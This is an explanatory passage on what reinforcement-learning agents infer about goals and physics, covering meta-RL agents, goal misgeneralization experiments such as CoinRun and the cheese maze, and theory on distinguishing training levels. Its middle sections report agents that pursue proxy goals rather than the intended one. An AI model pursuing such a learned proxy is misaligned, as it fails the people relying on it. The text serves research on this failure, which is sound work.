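DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), had much more to work out than the robots. It acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of cubes, spheres and pyramids, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has its own production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. XLand can hide a whole rule from the agent, or just one of its objects or the relation that triggers it.

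The goals also varied from task to task, but the agent always received its goal in coded form. The code specified a relation (such as holding or being near), the shapes and colours of the objects involved, and whether the relation should be true or false. The agent earned reward only while the goal was satisfied.

An episode consists of several trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Training episodes had one to six trials, with tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. When given more trials, the agent scored higher in the last trial on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks hand-written by the developers, it improved over about as many trials as human players did.

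In one hand-written task, "Wrong Pair Disappears", the agent's input specifies the goal of holding a black cube and shows that two rules exist, but not what they are. The world starts without a black cube. One rule creates it when the right objects are combined, and the other destroys objects the agent needs.

In a typical episode, the agent explores, picks up objects and brings them together. If it triggers the destructive rule, it can no longer make the black cube in that trial. When the world resets, the objects return to their starting places, but the agent still remembers what happened and can try a different combination. When a black cube appears, the agent picks it up and receives reward for as long as it holds it. In later trials, it collects and combines the right objects more quickly. With eight trials, more than it ever had in training, its score in the last trial came close to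 that of a version trained further on the test tasks.

The agent knew from the start that it should hold a black cube, and it learned how to make one. The production rules it learned are part of the dynamics. An observer who couldn't see the agent's input might conclude that it had discovered its goal, because it tries different things until one earns a reward and then repeats what worked. The equivalent in the grid would be a lamp that shines blue in a room with two grey blocks, one of which turns blue when touched. An agent that touches the wrong block learns about the blocks, not about which colour is rewarded.

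Four of the hand-written tasks, called "Same signature", isolate rule inference especially well. They have the same layout, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, so a player can tell them apart only by trying things out. In one, the player has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. In the fourth, it has to destroy a black sphere before making a yellow cube, because otherwise both are destroyed as soon as the sphere "sees" the cube.

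The test set contains no matching group of tasks with the same layout and rules but different, unstated goals. The closest is a pair of memory tasks in the same world. The agent has to go right to reach a yellow cube in one and left to reach a black cube in the other, but in both, the input specifies which cube to find.

There is a good argument that the Adaptive Agent could still infer a goal. In a task called "3 spheres jumbled", only one of three spheres creates the goal object when picked up, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. An ideal player that starts with a random guess succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial and 2/3 in the second, and always succeeds from the third trial on. Playing this way takes the same kind of memory as finding out which colour is rewarded in the grid.

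But the right sphere also produces a visible object that matches the coded goal, so the agent can recognize success without using the reward as evidence of what its goal is. The agent receives its previous reward as an input, but the reward never contradicts the code. Because the code is right in every episode, the agent gains nothing by learning to override it. A network trained this way might still be able to learn a goal from rewards, but none of these tasks requires it to.

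The usual definition of a task makes it easy to miss whether an agent has inferred its goal or only the physics. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of the research that led to the Adaptive Agent, includes both a reward function and a transition function in its definition of a task. An agent that adapts to new tasks may therefore have inferred either or both. The Adaptive Agent's new tasks differed in both, but it was given the goal and had to discover only the rules.

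### Robots of 2025 and 2026

More recent robots adapt to much larger changes. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single network to control many simulated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The simulator generated the bodies at random and varied their physics. The network's memory covers up to about the last 18 seconds and persists when the robot falls and starts again.

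Researchers tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten robot models it had never trained on, and scored the distance covered towards a random goal from 0 to 1. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for networks trained specifically for each robot. A network that was told the robot's body structure but had a much shorter memory averaged 0.78. When the researchers locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, which had never happened in training, it walked on its other three legs. When they locked the wheels of a wheeled robot, it switched to walking.

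Liu and colleagues rewarded a network for following a movement command and penalized it for things like jerky motion. The network acts on a history of states and actions that does not include rewards. Its internal activity was similar for all bodies in the first second, but after five seconds it had separated into distinct clusters for four humanoid robots. So the network identified which body it was controlling, but it received its goal from the command.

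Drones show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate teacher network for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. It adapts to an unfamiliar quadrotor within milliseconds. The tests included following a set flight path in wind, while being poked, and with different propellers.

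Research in 2026 still focuses on hidden physics. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) varies the body mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength of simulated legged robots. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) uses robots that handle doors and bars and update a belief after seeing each action's outcome. Its tests check whether a belief formed on one door carries over to a door with a different shape but the same mechanism, and whether a small network can estimate a bar's centre of mass from the belief.

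One recent system did have to work out a target that it was not told. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) randomized the physics in five simulated tasks. The reward function was fixed in three of them, but in the other two the hidden physics also determined the target. In a sorting task, for example, a robot arm had to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right without being told their mass. The system includes a network that learned to estimate the hidden values, trained with the true values as the correct answers. The full system scored about 555 on the sorting task, while the best standard algorithm scored about 230.

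This case is like the grid in which blue is rewarded whenever the wind blows east. An object's mass is a goal cue, and the arm uses it to find out where the object should go, but all its evidence is physical. If the rule were reversed so that heavy objects belonged on the right, the arm would keep moving them to the left, because they would feel the same and the system doesn't take the reward as an input.

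| Agent | What varied in training | How the agent got its goal | Reward among its inputs | What it had to infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand | Physics and target | Told the target | No | Physics |
| Cassie | Physics | Told the speed; fixed reward formula | No | Physics, mainly the pelvis's centre of mass |
| Adaptive Agent | Maps, rules and goals | Told the goal in code | Yes | Hidden rules |
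| LocoFormer | Bodies and physics | Told the command | No | Body and physics |
| PrivilegedDreamer, sorting task | Mass, which set the target | Worked it out from the mass | No | Mass |

These agents infer physics, or at least the parts of it that affect how they should act. The same results are no evidence for or against goal inference. As the table shows, four of the five agents never receive a reward as input, so they can't use past rewards to work out a goal. The fifth, the Adaptive Agent, does receive rewards, but they only confirm its goal code.

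## What goal do agents trained on randomized maps learn?

Most of the agents described so far received their goal as an input. An agent trained only on randomized maps usually doesn't, because its reward function is the same in every episode. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn an undesired goal even when the designer specified the reward correctly.

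Suppose that touching the red block in the grid earns the reward in every training episode, that the walls change each time, and that the simulator always places the red block further east than the blue one. The rules "touch red" and "touch the block further east" then both score 10 in every training episode, so the reward doesn't favor either one. If the simulator later places the blocks at random, an agent that touches red still scores 10, while an agent that touches the eastern block averages 5. Both agents find their way through unfamiliar walls equally well, because training varied the walls, though not the order of the blocks.

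### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments to show this, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new level, and so a new map, for each episode. Their agents had no memory because the networks were feedforward.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. At test time, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

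Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. When that share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin and ran on to the end far less often, and larger shares made this failure rarer still. The researchers also measured how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained only with coins at the end of a level hit the coin slightly more often than that, so the coin had a slight effect on them.

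Another game put a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. At test time it could be anywhere, but the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found the cheese when it could be anywhere in the maze, but the agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

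In the keys-and-chests experiment, the proxy goal of collecting keys never perfectly matched the intended goal of opening chests, even in training. The agent uses one key to open each chest and earns reward only for chests. Training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels held twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

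An agent that scores badly on a new map may be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal, so they also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of a path through the world. The path comes either from an agent that pursues some reward function or from a "device", an arbitrary rule that assigns actions to states without pursuing a goal. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the true reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. They computed both probabilities in a small grid world. When a policy walked to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, where lower means a better fit. When a policy got stuck after its starting place moved, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable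 in larger worlds, so in the games the evidence for a wrong goal is the agent's behavior.

That evidence doesn't always point to one goal. The training algorithm in these experiments produces an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The same training on the same reward had given the actor the proxy "move right" and the critic the proxy "be at the wall".

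### Levels that tell two goals apart

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how many informative levels training needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues answer it in theory and then in three grid worlds. Their theory assumes that the agent sees the whole level. For a level θ and a policy π, write V^R(π; θ) for the expected return under the true reward function R, and R̃ for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

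$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. In the grid, if red lies further east in all ten rounds, the episode is non-distinguishing for the proxy "touch the eastern block". If blue lies further east in three of the rounds, an agent pursuing the proxy loses 3 of 10 points. With scores rescaled to 0 to 1, that episode is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.3.

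The definition deliberately treats the two goals differently because agents are trained only on the true reward. Training pushes an agent away from the proxy only on levels where pursuing it lowers the true reward, so levels where pursuing the true goal would lower the proxy reward don't matter.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift as one where C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing levels. As before, they assume that training may return any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

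Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε and returns lie between 0 and 1, one of the policies that training may return is perfectly optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal. The proof takes a policy π that pursues the proxy everywhere, and compares it with a policy π* that is optimal for the true goal in every level. On non-distinguishing levels, π earns as much as π*. On the others it can lose at most 1, and they have a total weight of α, so

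$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\;\ge\;V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\alpha\;\ge\;V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

where Λ^train is the mix of training levels. In deployment, π loses more than C on a share β of the levels. If α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the agent is within 1% of the best training score and loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, not that training will find such a policy.

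Theorem 2 concerns a different training objective. The regret of a policy in a level is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret on the mix of levels where its regret is largest. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this optimum also earns within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. Because the agent sees the level, one policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on its worst mix, and therefore at most ε in deployment.

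In the grid, an adversary facing an agent that always touches the eastern block would place blue in the east every time until the agent changed. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is, but must be able to generate the distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both, but acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in rare cases of this kind.

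Their experiments used 13-by-13 mazes and agents that saw the whole maze but had no memory. In the first world, cheese usually lies in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go there. In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. To make the agent more likely to go to the dish, they encoded the dish's position six times in its observation and the cheese's position once. In the third world, levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and they also tested 0 and 100% for comparison.

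Agents trained with domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to behave correctly in the corner and key worlds, but only 1% in the dish world. Below these thresholds, they still did well on ordinary levels but collected the proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Longer training made the agents in the dish world slightly more robust.

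Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated minimax regret with two existing methods that store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One, a form of prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels already drawn from the training mix. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in a level, and a practical one is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also computed the true best return with a search algorithm, which is feasible only in small worlds like these.

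In the corner world, every regret-based method learned to fetch the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with the exact best return was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. It found few useful levels but increased their number by adding edited copies.

In the key world, ACCEL with the practical estimate of the highest possible return did worse than plain domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that world's distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance, and the estimate came out too low. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods could not amplify them unless the edits could create new ones by moving the cheese. With such edits, ACCEL succeeded even when it started with none.

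Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that looks for levels with low return instead of high regret. In the corner world, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents learned very little. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has a regret of 0.

### Which goal wins when no level decides

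If no training levels distinguish between possible goals, the theorems don't determine which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so it couldn't rely on the line's position. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 mazes, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned the right goal only if the designer wanted yellow things rather than lines.

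The agent seems to have generalized by colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They shrank the mazes to five by five cells, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. They also noticed that the original game scaled its images down so far that lines became invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference in visibility, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

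An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, so a network can find it using either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of them preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers swapped the red line for a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

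With plain black backgrounds, roughly half of 100 new agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly each agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which could differ between seeds. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

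Brown and Young looked for patterns across many training histories. They trained 298 agents to reach one goal object or two in succession, in some cases with a second object in the maze that gave no reward. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

In their model, the scores s_A and s_B of two objects determine how often an agent reaches A first:

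$$P(\text{A before B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

This replaces 276 preferences with 24 scores. If an agent tended to choose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses, no set of scores could describe it. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted about 90% of the rest (89.73%, leaving out near-ties), so the agents' preferences were largely consistent. Training did not require this consistency, although many of the agents had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

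Shape affected these preferences more than colour did. Crosses attracted the agents most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. Langosco and colleagues found that colour outweighed shape, but the experiments used different networks and objects, and the work on colour channels suggests that neither ranking holds in general. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known bias of convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network they used.

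Agents kept goals from early training through later training. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two goal objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. An agent that already goes to red things can reach a red cross without learning much about crosses.

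Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It simulates how each training stage would raise or lower the value of each feature, using 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents. When fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 79% of the time. A version based only on the last training stage was right 72% of the time, which is further evidence that the earlier stage also affected preferences. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so the order of the stages mattered less than their content. The study used only one seed for each training history. Because seeds made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than the result for any one agent.

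### One fixed goal or a goal that depends on the map

Each object's score averages an agent's choices over 100 mazes, so it could hide a preference that changes from one maze to the next. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right.

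The network ran through 10,000 mazes. In 5,239 of them, the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In others it walked past the turning to the cheese and headed for the corner. A statistical model correctly predicted which would happen in 82.4% of new cases, using three measurements of the maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the split to the cheese.

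Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choices even after they controlled for walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall drew the network more strongly than cheese that was equally far to walk but further away on the screen. This is evidence against the objection that the agent's goal never changed, and that it always valued both places but valued each one less the further it had to walk. Such an agent would also take the cheese when it was near, but its choices would depend only on walking distance.

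Mini and colleagues found similar evidence inside the network. About halfway through it, 11 of 128 channels (groups of activations) tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place, it changed in 11%. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze. So the network had a mechanism for going to the cheese, and the layout influenced whether that mechanism determined the mouse's route.

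In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger proposed a general account of this kind, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as if the map contained an instruction. They call this implicit goal conditioning. They studied a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and they often could not explain the choice. Their hypothesis fits the maze network well, but their own agents offer only weak support for it.

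Changes of this kind can occur without goal inference, even if they look like it. An observer who sees an agent head for the cheese in one maze and for the corner in another might think that it has worked out what each maze rewards. But an agent in the grid could touch red unless a blue block is within two cells, in which case it touches blue. Its target would vary from round to round, although no reward had ever influenced the choice. An agent's behaviour therefore has three possible explanations, which differ in what would change its target.

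| Reading | What changes the agent's target within its lifetime of fixed weights | Support in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | Nothing | Good for CoinRun and for most object preferences |
| A goal triggered by the map | Features such as how close the cheese is | Good for the maze network of Mini and colleagues, tentative for the agents of Dorn and colleagues |
| A goal inferred from evidence | Anything that shows which reward applies, such as a touch that fails to pay | None |

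These experiments don't support goal inference because of how the researchers set them up. The coin, cheese, key and object agents had no memory, so they couldn't compare an earlier reward with a later one. In the coin and cheese games, the episode also ended as soon as the agent earned its first reward. Within any one stage of training, the reward function was the same in every level. So although the closeness of the cheese affected the agent's choice, it carried no information about which reward applied. Brown and Young did change the goal object between stages, but the agents adapted because the optimizer changed their weights.

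None of these agents needed to infer a goal that varied, so their failures don't show that agents can't infer one. Memory alone would not have given them a reason to learn to do this, because an agent gains nothing by checking which goal is rewarded when it is always the same one. The successes don't show goal inference either. An agent trained with coins in random places can learn the intended goal of going to the coin wherever it is, but that goal is still fixed.

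Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theory indicates what would change this. They extend Theorem 2 to agents that can't see everything about a level, and the rewarded colour in the grid can count as a hidden part of the level. Suppose either colour may be rewarded, there is no lamp, and the agent remembers its touches. An agent that always touches red has a regret of 10 points when blue is rewarded. The agent with the smallest worst-case regret picks its first block at random and switches if the touch fails. It loses half a point on average, whichever colour is rewarded. The guarantee becomes looser by up to that amount, because no agent can know the colour before its first touch. An adversary that controlled the reward as well as the map would therefore push an agent towards inferring its goal, but in the three grid worlds the adversary could choose only the map.

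## What do agents infer when the reward varies between training episodes?

A designer can vary the reward without using an adversary. In the grid without a lamp, rewarding red in half the episodes and blue in the other half is enough to make remembering past rewards useful. Researchers have trained agents on tasks of this kind since 2016, and some of those agents do find a hidden goal. Telling which ones do takes some care, because many "new tasks" show the agent its goal, and an agent can sometimes recognize a task without using the reward.

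### RL² and task inference

RL², a method from 2016, is the simplest approach. A recurrent network plays trials, each made up of several consecutive episodes of the same task. At every step it receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial begins with a new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the reward over the whole trial. The network therefore gets more reward if its memory of the early episodes improves the later ones, though nothing in the procedure explicitly requires inference.

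The reward input is essential when the reward varies between episodes. The robot hand, Cassie and LocoFormer all had memory but never received their rewards as input. Humplik and colleagues point out that a policy depending on past rewards goes beyond the usual theory of partially observed problems, in which the agent remembers only observations and actions.

Their own agents had a belief network that estimated the task. It learned from true descriptions of the training tasks, such as the location of the goal, and didn't need them at test time. In one of their environments, Noisy target, a rolling robot looks for an invisible target in a square. On every other step it receives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is min(0.5, 1/(1 + d²)), where d is its distance from the target. At a distance of 3 it gets a 1 on about one in ten of these steps, so it has to combine many results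 to estimate how far away the target is. The agent with the belief network outperformed a plain RL²-style agent in this environment, and also in tasks with a hidden running speed or a hidden place on a semicircle.

How an agent searches shows what it has understood about its goal. When the target lay somewhere on a semicircle and agents were rewarded only for reaching it, the belief agent swept as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode and didn't return to parts it had already searched, so it was using the absence of reward as evidence. PEARL, a 2019 method that samples one guess about the task and acts on it, tried a single spot per episode until it found the right one.

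In Numpad, another of their tasks, the robot has to roll over tiles in a secret order and gets a reward of 1 each time it first completes a longer part of the sequence. The belief network's probability for the true sequence rose rapidly whenever the robot discovered a new tile. But the tiles also light up while the robot follows the right order and go dark when it makes a mistake. Because the lights give information about the goal too, success on Numpad doesn't show that the robot relied on the reward.

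### Which part of the task is hidden?

In the standard benchmarks that vary the reward, the body and the physics stay the same. A simulated cheetah has to run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction, or a point has to reach an unknown place. Other benchmarks in the same simulators keep "run forward" as the goal and change the body's mass or the friction. Papers often group both kinds together, as *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does, and an average over both can't show whether an agent infers the goal or the physics.

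The speed task isolates goal inference, because the target speed varies while the cheetah's legs work the same way. The inference is also easy. In the task's usual form, the agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its speed and the target. If it runs at 1 metre per second and its penalty corresponds to a gap of 0.5, the target must be 0.5 or 1.5 metres per second. The agent can find out which by running at another speed.

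*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent on several benchmarks that hide different things. Within an episode, the agent's memory is a small model that takes a gradient step on every new input, which includes the latest reward. The gradient steps change only this memory, which starts afresh in each episode, while the trained weights stay fixed. The agent also keeps a summary of each past episode. It did well on the hidden-speed task from the first test episode.

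Switching off the memory's updates within the episode was more informative. In ML1, a benchmark from the Meta-World set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent can't see the goal's coordinates. On ML1's pushing task, the agent without updates started much lower than the full agent and was still behind it after 25 episodes. The updates made little difference on ML10, where the observation includes the goal's coordinates and only the type of task is unknown. In PointMaze, where the agent gets reward only at the goal position, performance dropped a lot without the updates.

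So the same agent needs its within-episode memory most in tasks where the goal is hidden. A high score on ML10 would be weak evidence of goal inference, even though its tasks are more varied than ML1's. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the memory also stores positions and movements.

In PointMaze, Najar and colleagues also measured the fraction of the area visited in one episode that the agent revisited in the next. It was 0.79 for METTA and 1.00 for an older transformer agent, which kept retracing the same area. METTA reached the goal or ran out of time after 195 steps on average, compared with 373 for the older agent. METTA still revisited much of the same area, so it was far from the ideal search.

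Language models add a different complication because the prompt usually states the objective. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games with a method called ORBIT. The model plays each game instance three times in a row with the whole transcript in view, and earns a point for every success. The researchers then tested the models on two games not used in training. In Maze, the model has to get from a start to a goal while seeing only the four neighbouring cells. In Mastermind, it has to guess a secret three-digit code, using black and white pegs as feedback.

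On its third attempt, an ORBIT-trained model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games. The untrained model succeeded in 22% and 27%. A model trained on the same five games as the ORBIT model, but only to win single episodes, succeeded in 45% and 21%. ORBIT improves learning from earlier attempts, but the Maze prompt tells the model to reach the goal, so the model only has to find the map, including the goal's location.

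Mastermind is a borderline case. The code determines which guess earns the reward, so it is formally a hidden part of the reward function. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes and only three guesses per episode, so remembering earlier episodes helps. But the prompt includes the rule that a correct guess wins, and the pegs reveal the code, so a good player could find it without receiving any reward.

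| Task | What the agent sees or is told | What it has to find out | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with hidden speed | Its own movement | Target speed | Reward |
| Meta-World ML1 | The scene, without the goal's coordinates | Place of the goal | Reward |
| Meta-World ML10 | The scene, with the goal's coordinates | Type of task | Observations and reward |
| PointMaze | Its own position | Place of the goal | Reward, paid only at the goal |
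| ORBIT, Maze | Objective and neighbouring cells | Map, including the goal's location | Neighbouring cells |
| ORBIT, Mastermind | Objective | Secret code | Pegs |
| ORBIT, rock-paper-scissors | Objective | Opponent's habits | Results of earlier rounds |

### A hidden reward place in a familiar grid

Some of the clearest evidence for goal inference comes from an experiment in which only the reward could reveal the goal. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on a five-by-five grid. Moves always worked the same way, but the cell that gave a reward changed from task to task. Each cell also had its own code, a list of ten numbers that Fang and Rajan drew again for every task. The network therefore couldn't recognize cells from earlier tasks and had to work out from experience how the codes were arranged on the grid.

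The network received the record of a random walk through the grid rather than exploring for itself. Each entry held a cell, the move from it, the next cell and the reward. The network then had to name the best move from a query cell. During training, Fang and Rajan supplied the correct move, computed from the true reward location. At test time the network had only the record, with new codes and with reward locations held out of training.

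After the walk had hit the rewarded cell once, the network's return was already close to the maximum, even though each test started at least six moves from the goal. Further visits added little. Two standard learning algorithms, trained from scratch on the same record until they stopped improving, did worse. They lacked what the network had learned from many earlier grids, such as the fact that moving right undoes moving left.

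The network also found shortcuts. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, often through cells that the recorded walk had never entered. A random policy would take the shortest route 2% of the time, and a network that replayed the recorded path would not take it at all.

The agent could have inferred the goal only from the reward entries in the record. The walk was random, so its course didn't depend on where the reward was. Fang and Rajan drew the cells' codes independently of the reward, and the moves were the same in every task.

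They also looked inside the network to see how it used this evidence. Activity at the second layer revealed the position of the query cell and the direction from there to the goal. Blocking access at that layer to memories of places near the goal made the choices worse, while blocking memories of places along the way had much less effect. The network seems to arrange the cells as on a map, work out the direction to the goal and move that way. It did equally well from cells that the walk had visited only before the first reward, so it could combine an old memory of a place with a later memory of the reward.

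In a second set of tasks, the map varied too. Fang and Rajan used tree-shaped mazes with up to seven levels, in which each junction leads to at most two others further down. The reward was always at a dead end. They trained the network on irregular trees and tested it on a complete one with 127 nodes. This network therefore had to infer both the layout and the goal, and it again learned after a few rewards.

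The tree needs a different strategy. In the complete maze, the correct move is down at only the six nodes that lead from the root to the reward. At the reward the agent should stay, and at the other 120 nodes it should go back up. A network that always went up would therefore choose correctly at almost every node but never reach the reward from the root. Fang and Rajan found that the network labelled its memories of moves on the rewarded route, so the goal had changed what it stored about individual moves. If it had no labelled memory of the current node, it went up. When they let the last layer attend only to memories off the route, the network performed worse.

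They then set every reward in the record to zero and examined the network's internal map. In the square grid, the map matched the true layout about as well as before, so the network had learned the geography from the moves alone, just as the belief over wind and colour separates when the two are independent. In the trees, removing the rewards changed the internal map more. This fits the labelling of the rewarded route, though it could have other causes. These comparisons measure the network's representations, not its return, so they show that it didn't need the rewards to learn the map. The evidence that it needed them to infer the goal comes from the design of the records.

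In every task exactly one place gives reward, so the network only has to infer which one. The experiment does not show whether the network could discover that a place should be avoided, or that two places give reward in alternation.

### Two plates and a power adapter

The robot arm in *VLRLA* faced almost the same problem as an agent in the grid without a lamp. The table held a green plate, a yellow plate and a power adapter. The instruction was to put the adapter "into the plate", but only one colour of plate earned a reward. A large pre-trained model with frozen weights turned camera images and instructions into movements. A smaller trained module with memory received past actions and rewards and adjusted that model's output.

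The researchers trained the module on 185 successful demonstrations, 93 with the green plate and 92 with the yellow one, after replacing the original instructions with the ambiguous instruction. They assembled each training history from a first attempt with an arbitrary score of 1 or 0, followed by attempts that all reached the correct plate. The module had to learn that the correct plate was the one in the first attempt if that attempt scored 1, and the other plate if it scored 0.

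They also built pairs of histories with the same instruction and the same movements in the first attempt, but opposite scores. The robot should repeat its choice in one history and switch in the other, and it can tell them apart only by the score. These pairs directly teach it to switch after a failure.

In 44 runs on the real robot, the success rate rose after the first episode, when the first reward became available, and kept rising. Together with the paired training, this is good evidence that the robot used its reward to infer the goal.

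The training data had two gaps, however. First, every recorded attempt ended with the adapter on a plate, so a score of 0 always meant the wrong colour. On the real robot, a dropped adapter also scores 0, but that 0 is no evidence about the colour. An ideal agent would check what happened to the adapter before interpreting the score, but nothing in training required the module to do so. Second, every attempt after the first succeeded, so from the third attempt on, the module could copy the previous plate and ignore the score. Training therefore required it to read a reward only once.

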